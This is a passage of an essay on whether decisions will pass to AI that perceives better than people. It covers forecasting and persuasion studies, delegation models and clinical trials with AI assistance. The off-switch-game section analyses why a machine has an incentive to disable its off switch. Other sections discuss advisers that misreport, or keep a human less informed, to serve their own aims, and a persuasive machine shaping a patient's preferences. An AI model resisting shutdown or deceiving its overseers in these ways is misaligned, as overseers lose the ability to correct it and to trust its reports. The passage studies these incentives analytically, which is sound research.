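The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this kind of limit in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, where speed counts, but argue that in many other areas most of the remaining error is irreducible and trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

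Machine forecasting has since improved quickly. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* called geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", because the data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past events are comparable. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a team of bots a score of −1.25 against a team of professional forecasters, where 0 is a tie. That difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' score was −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

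By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

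Much of this success comes from doing more research than people have time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. One agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The author used to think that subjective judgment mattered more, but now suspects that people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

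Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* disputes that AI has overtaken the organisation's Superforecasters, because nobody has yet held a proper contest between them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable, since the July comparison used human forecasts from 2024. By contrast, *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says both of their predictions have been falsified or soon will be. For forecasting, "soon will be" is the better guess. Matching the best humans isn't yet meaningfully outperforming them, but the bots closed most of a large gap in under a year.

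How far machines can surpass human accuracy depends on how much of the remaining error can be eliminated. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Sports are a special case because leagues use salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched. Skilled forecasters improved on uninformed guesses by 0.04 Brier points in sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. The post roughly estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62%.

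Gains of that size improve a decision only when they change it. In the cyst example, surgery raises the chance of survival whenever the chance of cancer is above about 11%. A patient who only wants to live would choose surgery if her estimate were corrected from 8% to 16%, but correcting it from 20% to 28% would make no difference because she would already have chosen surgery.

The evidence against a ceiling near the human level is stronger for persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, been paid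 to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the slow human output that Zheng and Meister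 measured at the keyboard.

People give up nothing by changing an opinion, so this experiment doesn't test persuasion against self-interest. A later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came closer, with AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests because people often give to charity willingly. So their narrow prediction about self-interest remains untested, though their reason for it looks wrong, because some of the best-trained arguers in the world turned out to be well short of the limit of persuasion.

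Persuasion also gives a reason to doubt step 3. A machine could win an argument by making more claims per minute, without having seen anything its opponent missed, so a person could have the right answer and still lose.

### When performance is all a decision needs

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the whole comparison between machines and humans. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* recounts Vallor's challenge to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast range of tasks. In Vallor's view, "superhuman" means human, but more so. We don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. Colossus, a British wartime computer, broke codes faster than people could, but doing more tasks wouldn't make such a machine more than a person. Someone who treats playing with a child as a search for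 the most efficient solution has also misunderstood the activity.

Step 3 does not depend on the word. The woman with the cyst wants her scan read correctly, whether or not the reader can love or grieve. The commanders who used Colossus needed the text of the enemy's messages. Vallor accepts many cases like these, and would happily have machines fill in tax forms, clean up polluted land, and analyse climate data and supply chains. In all these cases, people can describe a good result without mentioning who produced it.

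Other decisions are harder to separate from the person who makes them. A prisoner seeking parole may want to be heard by someone who understands what another two years in prison would mean. A program might predict reoffending more accurately than the parole board and still be unable to give the prisoner that. The same is true of an apology or a verdict by one's peers. Vallor's objection has force here because people care partly about how somebody reaches the decision. The choice about surgery involves both kinds of decision. Reading the scan is purely a matter of performance, but nobody can say whether operating is better until somebody has ranked the outcomes.

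### Could a machine perceive what people want?

Decision theory won't supply the ranking because, as Dominitz and Manski explain, it takes the decision-maker's preferences as given. But a preference is also a fact about a person, and a machine might be able to detect it. Harari imagines an algorithm that would do this from blood pressure and brain activity. A program that had read ten years of the woman's messages might predict her answer about surgery better than her doctor or her children could.

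But her behaviour would be an ambiguous clue. If she refuses the operation, she may think that four extra chances in 100 aren't worth months of recovery. Or she may want those four chances badly but wrongly believe that surgery offers only one. The refusal looks the same in both cases, and a thousand more from patients like her wouldn't show which explanation is right. A machine could ask what she believes and correct her, as a good doctor would. But a person facing her first serious operation may have no settled preference until she talks it over, and the conversation helps to shape the one she forms. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found, a persuasive machine might create the preference that it then reports as hers.

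Even if the machine avoids all this and knows exactly what she would choose, that knowledge doesn't give it the right to book the operation. A husband may know how his wife will vote, but he can't cast her ballot. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree still has to ask her, because it is her body and she may change her mind on the morning of the operation. When a patient is unconscious, relatives and doctors act on what they know of her wishes, but they must first follow a rule about who may speak for her. Under that rule, her son may come before a friend who knows her better.

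If a machine would serve a woman's wishes better than she does, she has a good reason to consult it, or even to let it decide for her, provided that its aims match hers. Even if people often choose badly by their own standards, the machine's authority to decide would come from her permission, and its accuracy would only be her reason for giving it.

Juliette Kayyem, a former American homeland security official, draws a similar line for public decisions in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. She wants predictive tools to "take me up to the point of decision", with human judgment and responsibility from there on. Public decisions affect many people, whose preferences conflict. Suppose two patients need a hospital's one free operating slot, and a machine can measure precisely how much each wants it and predict precisely how each would fare. The hospital still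 has to decide whether age, severity of illness or time spent waiting should count most, and observing the patients more closely won't settle that.

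## When the better-informed party should decide

Step 4 is the forecast that decisions will pass to whoever decides better. People hand over decisions for many reasons, including cost and habit, but sometimes they do it because it is rational to let a better-informed party decide. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out when it is rational. In their simplest models, both parties want the same thing and differ only in what they know.

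### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch.

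The players are a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's only aim is to get the human the best result. It moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

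| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Say the robot puts a 60% chance on U being +10 and a 40% chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, waiting beats the robot's next-best move by

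min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]},

where E stands for an average. The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Both are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, so it does best to wait. The human's choice reveals whether the action is good. A power cut would also stop the robot, but at random, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to one.

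The result assumes that the human chooses well. If the human is right with probability p, waiting is worth 6p − 4(1 − p), which exceeds 2 only when p is above 60%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the human has to be right more than 95% of the time. So when the possible gain and harm are equal, the robot should wait only for a human who is right more often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. As robots learn more about what people want, the same reasoning will apply to more adults.

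### When each side sees part of the situation

The human in this game knows everything that matters, but step 2 of the argument is that machines will know more than humans. Garber and colleagues therefore changed the game so that the human and the machine each make their own observations, and neither necessarily knows the whole situation.

They proved that a party with redundant observations never needs to be given the decision. If the machine's observations are redundant, it can always wait for the human without loss. If the human's are redundant, as with the person who only repeated the machine's reading and sometimes got it wrong, the machine never needs to wait. The party that sees more can always imitate the other, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem.

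That supports step 4, but only where one side's observations add nothing. Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game shows what can happen when each side sees something the other misses. A user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works only on version 1.0 ("legacy") or only on version 2.0 ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

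| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user has to answer without knowing the type. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then gives 3 or −1. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which gives 0 or 5. The average is

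(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The whole improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused in case it was modern.

An assistant that never asked would run legacy code and discard modern code, for an average of only 1/2. So the user decides better overall, but the assistant should still decide half of the cases by itself. The best arrangement here divides the decisions between the two, whereas in step 4 they pass to whoever decides better.

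If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer if it can report everything it has observed. But people can take in only a small part of what a machine observes, and a little more communication doesn't always make the machine defer more. In some games, adding a single message to the machine's vocabulary turns a machine that always defers into one that almost never does.

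### How a better-informed human can get fewer decisions

Giving the human more information can also reduce the machine's deference. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0. The six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
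| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code would then do harm on average, and agrees if it is 2. The assistant's best policy is to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose the user can now see the whole version number. She still refuses on 1.0, but she agrees on 1.1, where the average of −2 and +3 is positive. This improves the result for type B code, which gives +3 on 1.1. It worsens the result for type A code, because she still refuses it on 1.0, where it would give +1, and now accepts it on 1.1, where it gives −2. Across the three versions, asking about type A code yields −2 + 3 = 1, while running it without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the assistant should stop asking about it. The average payoff then rises to 8/6, or 4/3, while the user makes fewer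 decisions.

If the human and the machine both play as well as possible, more information never lowers the payoff they can reach. But a human who doesn't consider why the machine is asking can end up worse off with more information, and the machine may then have an incentive to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues use another example to show that giving the machine less information doesn't reliably make it defer.

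People may have reason to object even if the machine acts alone only when that raises the human's own payoff, because the payoffs in a model may not cover everything people care about. The user might want the assistant to ask before it deletes anything, even if asking leads to slightly worse results.

Both off-switch games also rest on strong assumptions. The basic results require a rational human and a machine with the same payoffs. There is only one round, so nobody can correct a mistake later, and a machine can't avoid shutdown now to be useful tomorrow. The games also assume that asking takes no time, which is seldom true in a busy hospital. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant should stop asking altogether if the time lost to each question lowers the user's payoff by more than 2.5. Shared payoffs are the most important assumption for step 4, because a machine with different aims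 may use its better information for something the human doesn't want.

### How much bias is tolerable

A doctor has to choose the dose of a drug, and the harm to the patient grows with the square of the error. After examining the patient, the doctor is still uncertain about the right dose, and this uncertainty has variance h. If she chooses her best estimate, her average loss is h. A machine's estimate has a smaller variance, m, but the machine always gives a dose that is higher than its estimate by a fixed amount b, perhaps because its maker worries more about underdosing than she does. Its average loss, by her standards, is

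m + b²,

because the random errors and the constant bias don't reinforce each other on average. She should let the machine decide only if this is less than her own loss, which means

b² < h − m.

With h = 0.09 and m = 0.01, the doctor's typical error is 0.3 milligrams and the machine's is 0.1. The machine's bias then has to stay below √0.08, or about 0.28 milligrams. A machine with no random error could have a bias of up to 0.3 milligrams, the doctor's own typical error. Once a machine perceives well, further improvement therefore hardly increases the bias that the doctor should tolerate.

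Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, studied the same trade-off for financial advisers who earn commissions. In one version, the right amount to invest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an investor who decides alone has an average loss of 1/12. The adviser has a signal that is exactly right with probability t and is otherwise a random number. If the adviser has bias b, the investor's average loss from delegating is (1 − t²)/12 + b², so the investor does better by delegating only if b is less than about 0.29t. This limit is half as large for an adviser whose signal is right half the time as for one whose signal is always right.

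The investor can also delegate within limits. If a perfectly informed adviser wants 0.2 more than is right, the investor's average loss without a limit is 0.04, and forbidding any choice above 0.8 cuts it to about 0.029. A hospital could set a maximum dose for the same reason, but choosing a good limit requires some idea of the size and direction of the bias.

When the decision is yes or no, a better-informed delegate can be a worse choice than a less-informed one. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows this for a human delegate when the other source of information is an algorithm. Xu's example is the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically accepts the cases with the highest scores, and social workers decide the rest.

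Suppose the algorithm gives a report a 65% chance of being serious. The county wants to investigate anything above 30%, but a social worker who finds investigations burdensome investigates only above 60%. If the worker's own information can move the estimate only to 62% or 70%, the worker investigates either way, as the county would. If the worker has better information, which can move it to 50% or 80%, the worker drops the cases at 50%, and the county loses by delegating. If the information is better still and can move the estimate to 20% or 90%, the worker drops the cases at 20%, and the county gains because it would drop them too. Xu proves that delegating such a decision is strictly worthwhile only if the county, seeing what the worker sees, would make the same choice.

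### A bias nobody has measured

The condition b² < h − m assumes that the doctor knows b. If she doesn't, she has to use the average of b² over all the values b might have:

E[b²] = (average b)² + variance of b.

Perhaps she is 90% sure that the machine has no bias but thinks there is a 10% chance that it gives 1 milligram too much. Then E[b²] is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, which is more than 0.08, so she should keep the decision, even though the average bias is only 0.1 milligrams, well below 0.28. Possible biases in opposite directions don't cancel out either. If the machine gives either 0.3 milligrams too much or 0.3 too little, and she thinks the two are equally likely, the average bias is zero but E[b²] is 0.09, which is also more than 0.08.

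Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that classic models of delegation are unrealistic for AI because they assume a known bias. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alone, she would always open it and get 2 on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her aims, she could expect 2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob gets either a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 whenever he opens the box, and Alice doesn't know which. His decisions therefore bring her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

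A constant bias is easy to measure if somebody eventually learns the right answer. By averaging the machine's errors over 100 past patients, the doctor could estimate b to within about 0.01 milligrams. If nobody ever learns the right dose, she can only compare the machine's choices with her own, and she won't detect a bias she shares with the machine. She also can't tell from past patients how the machine will treat a kind of patient it has never treated before.

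Organisations that buy an AI model may not be able to remove its bias even if they find it, because they can write better instructions but can't undo the vendor's training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 decisions with two options each, changing the circumstances to see whether the models would change their recommendations. Park also compared Meta's model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave good reason to. When Park had the models rank the groups with a stake in a decision, this training changed which groups came first but didn't make the model neutral.

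### Asking for advice instead

The doctor could also keep the decision and ask the machine only for its estimate. If the machine reports honestly, she gets its information without its bias, and her average loss falls to m = 0.01. But an adviser with aims of its own may not report honestly. If it expects her to subtract b from its recommendation, it can add b twice.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information survives this kind of exaggeration, and Ottaviani applies their result. Suppose the right answer again lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser knows it exactly but wants a result 0.1 higher. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the answer is below or above 0.3. The listener then chooses the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the answer is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both.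 If the answer is lower, the adviser prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

The listener's average loss is about 0.031 with this advice and 0.083 without it. If the adviser decides, the average loss falls to b² = 0.01. Delegation is better here because a small, constant bias does less harm than the detail missing from the advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that people should delegate to a better-informed party rather than just ask its advice, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to their own uncertainty. In the example, advice becomes worthless once the bias reaches 0.25, but delegating remains better than deciding alone up to about 0.29.

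Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A likely reason is that an adviser who needs approval will propose what the other person will accept, so some of the adviser's information is lost again. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature on every machine decision might therefore get worse decisions than one that lets the machine decide.

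*Informational control and organizational design* shows that advice can nevertheless be better than delegation if the person can limit how precise the expert's information is. In the example, suppose the machine adviser learns only which quarter of the range contains the answer. Exaggerating would raise the decision by 0.25, but the adviser's preferred decision is only 0.1 higher than the person's, so it does best to tell the truth. The person's average loss falls to about 0.005, half the loss from delegating.

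These comparisons assume an adviser that distorts its reports whenever that serves its interests. If developers could build machines that report honestly, asking for advice would always be at least as good as delegating, apart from the time it takes a person to listen. Much of the case for letting biased machines decide therefore depends on the machines being dishonest or people being short of time.

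When an adviser serves many people at once, teaching some of them to be sceptical can hurt those who aren't. Ottaviani considers a population in which some people see through the adviser's exaggeration and others follow the advice literally. If half of them are sceptical and the adviser can't tell which half, it exaggerates by twice its bias. The sceptics work out the truth and lose nothing, but the trusting half end up 0.2 too high instead of 0.1, which makes their loss four times as large as if everyone had been trusting.

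### Trusting someone with every decision

It takes much stronger conditions to justify handing over every decision. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an expert as preferring to let the expert's opinions settle any decision, much as one might give somebody power of attorney. They prove that this preference is rational exactly when a condition they call total trust holds:

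E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

In words, whenever you learn that the expert expects some quantity X to be at least t, you expect the same. Delegation requires this. Suppose the condition fails for some X and t, and you are offered X at the price t. The expert would buy whenever its estimate was at least t, and you would expect to lose money on those purchases, so you would do better to refuse the offer yourself.

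You can have total trust in an expert without adopting their exact opinions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is far too cautious, giving a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40% chance when it is certain to stay dry. You think rain and dry weather are equally likely, and somebody offers you a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.5, you would break even on average deciding for yourself, while the forecaster would buy the ticket only on wet days. At 0.9, the forecaster wrongly refuses even on wet days, but you would have refused too. Whatever the price, you do at least as well by letting the forecaster choose.

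Total trust is demanding because it has to hold for every quantity. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, a radiologist could come to trust a program completely about signs of pancreatic cancer without trusting it about broken ribs.

Differences in aims make the condition even harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational to hand over every decision only if you would agree with the machine's ranking of any two actions after learning its beliefs and aims. Even a slight difference in aims can violate this condition, because some possible decisions will depend on that difference. For a limited range of decisions, much larger differences may be acceptable. A program with a slight preference for high doses can still be good at dosing, but the same preference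 might lead it to overspend if a hospital put it in charge of the drug budget.

A machine may also be worth delegating to because it has options that people lack, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another of their examples, Bob knows no more than Alice and wants the same things, but he can open two boxes that she can't, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Her best box is worth 2, so she should let him act for her even if he charges a small fee. Reach can also do harm. A trading program can accept offers that expire before a person could read them, and some may be much worse than any the person would have faced.

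### How real authority moves without a decision to move it

In most of these models, somebody chooses whether to hand over a decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority can move to the informed party even if the boss keeps the formal right to decide. Let E be the chance that the boss learns enough to choose for herself and e the chance that her subordinate does. Let α be the share of her best possible payoff that she gets from the subordinate's favourite option. If she keeps the formal right, she uses it when she is informed and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal. Her average payoff, as a share of the best possible, is

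E + (1 − E) × e × α.

If she gives the right away, the subordinate chooses whenever informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, so she gets

e × α + (1 − e) × E.

With a busy doctor as the boss, a program as the subordinate, and E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the doctor's expected payoff is 0.748 if she keeps the right to decide and 0.73 if she gives it up. The program's proposal settles 81% of cases if she keeps the right and 90% if she gives it up. Who holds the formal right affects the decision only when both are informed and disagree, so it matters less as the doctor learns about fewer cases.

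How much the doctor learns depends in turn on the program, because her gain from informing herself is proportional to 1 − αe. If the program improves so that e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her gain falls from 0.6 of the best possible payoff to 0.28. Each improvement therefore gives her a good reason to check less, which leaves more of the decision to the program. Urgent decisions have the same effect, because they leave her less time to check.

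Aghion and Tirole argue that bosses can also benefit from handing over the formal right to decide. Subordinates who expect a boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, and giving them formal authority restores their initiative. Software doesn't work less hard when people overrule it, so organisations have less need to give it formal authority and can leave their rules unchanged while real authority shifts to it.

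Keeping the power to reverse decisions afterwards doesn't fully prevent this. In one version of the model, the boss lets the subordinate go ahead but can stop a project later at a cost. She then stops only projects bad enough to justify that cost, and accepts smaller losses.

Park applies the same distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. For example, a doctor may choose freely between two treatments on a screen without learning that the program had ruled out a third.

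## What happened when better-perceiving machines joined human decisions

Hospitals, tennis tournaments and baseball leagues have brought in machines that perceive about as well as, or better than, the people already making the decisions. Their experience tests step 4, the forecast that decisions pass to whoever decides better. Researchers have also run hundreds of experiments in which people did a task with and without AI help.

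### Better than people alone, worse than the better party

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The experiments scored performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores,

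with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people working alone average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people working with AI average 75.

People with AI did better on average than people alone (effect size g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also measured the AI working alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

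*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a similar 2024 analysis by the same researchers, covered mostly older AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the machine, but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. A likely reason is that somebody has to settle disagreements. A person who is better at the task can often tell when the machine is wrong, while a person who is worse will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

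When a machine is better than people at a task, letting a person make the final decision tends to reduce accuracy. But in the 2026 data, AI assistance improved people's performance most where the AI was better than they were. A manager who compares staff with and without AI would therefore see a large gain, and might never learn that the AI alone would have done even better.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases to diagnose. Physicians who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the researchers didn't test either explanation.

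Results varied widely, and more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or office. Leaving out 8 unusual experiments out of the 54 that measured AI alone shrinks the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because the researchers pick the better of the human and the AI after seeing the scores, and the higher score is more likely to be inflated by luck. If the two were equally good and each average came from 50 trials, the higher average would exceed the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the loss.

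AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. A second AI, from another company, rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the averages or sample sizes.

Human-AI combinations did better, compared with whichever of the two was stronger alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a lead for further experiments, since they tested many features of the studies without correcting for chance findings. Suppose a job has two steps that must both be right. A machine gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 60%, while a person gets them right 70% and 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the machine alone succeeds in 57% of cases and the person alone in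 63%. If each does the step they are better at, they succeed in 85.5%, and neither has to judge whether the other is right. Dividing the work this way requires knowing beforehand who is better at which part.

### Following a wrong suggestion

The physicians with GPT-4 seem to have relied on it too little, but radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues relied too much on the advice they were given. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but in fact written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

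| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion wrong.

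This is strong evidence that automation bias exists but weak evidence of how much harm it does in clinics, because programs in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the answers. Some of the trust was reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is and sees ten correct answers in a row should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with how people treat advice in general than with machines.

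A program can also mislead by flagging nothing. Ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Training may not prevent such errors. In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model reasoned worse than those who received sound advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

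In all these experiments the doctors kept formal authority over every answer, but much of the real authority moved to the machine, even in cases where the machine was wrong. According to Step 4, decisions pass to whoever decides better, but a doctor looking at one scan can't observe who is deciding better, only the adviser's record or reputation.

### Breast screening with two readers, one reader and none

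In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which a program first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-scoring examinations, marks around suspicious areas. The trial measured a 44% reduction in readings, close to the 45% expected if a tenth of examinations score 10, since 100 women would then need 90 + 20 = 110 readings instead of 200.

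Sánchez reports that the procedure with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers, which appear between screenings, per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse.

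The gain for patients is harder to judge. Screening with the program found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Without the program, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated unnecessarily.

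In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, and people made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. The program determined how many radiologists read each scan and where they looked first. Any radiologist could reach a different conclusion from the program's, but nine scans in ten no longer had a second radiologist to check the first one's reading.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examined how radiologists worked with an AI program in the screening of 461,818 women in Germany. Several of the researchers work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the program. The 119 radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use it. The program marked more than half of all examinations "normal". If a radiologist cleared an examination that it rated highly suspicious, the radiologist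 saw an alert and had to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it.

Radiologists who used the program also overruled it in the other direction. Of 154,891 examinations that it had marked normal, they and their colleagues recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations, which would take a single reader about 84 hours at the average of 39 seconds each. For each cancer found, the recalls would also alarm 94 women who didn't have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations marked normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and recalls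 15% lower.

The human readings were almost redundant, except for those 20 women. Radiologists may also have found fewer cancers in these scans than they would have without the program. When both radiologists worked without it, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have marked normal, or about one in 4,300. Perhaps readers look less carefully at a scan marked "normal", as the British readers seem to have done when the AI gave no prompt. But the radiologists may also have used the program mostly for easier scans, and with so few cancers, chance could explain much of the difference.

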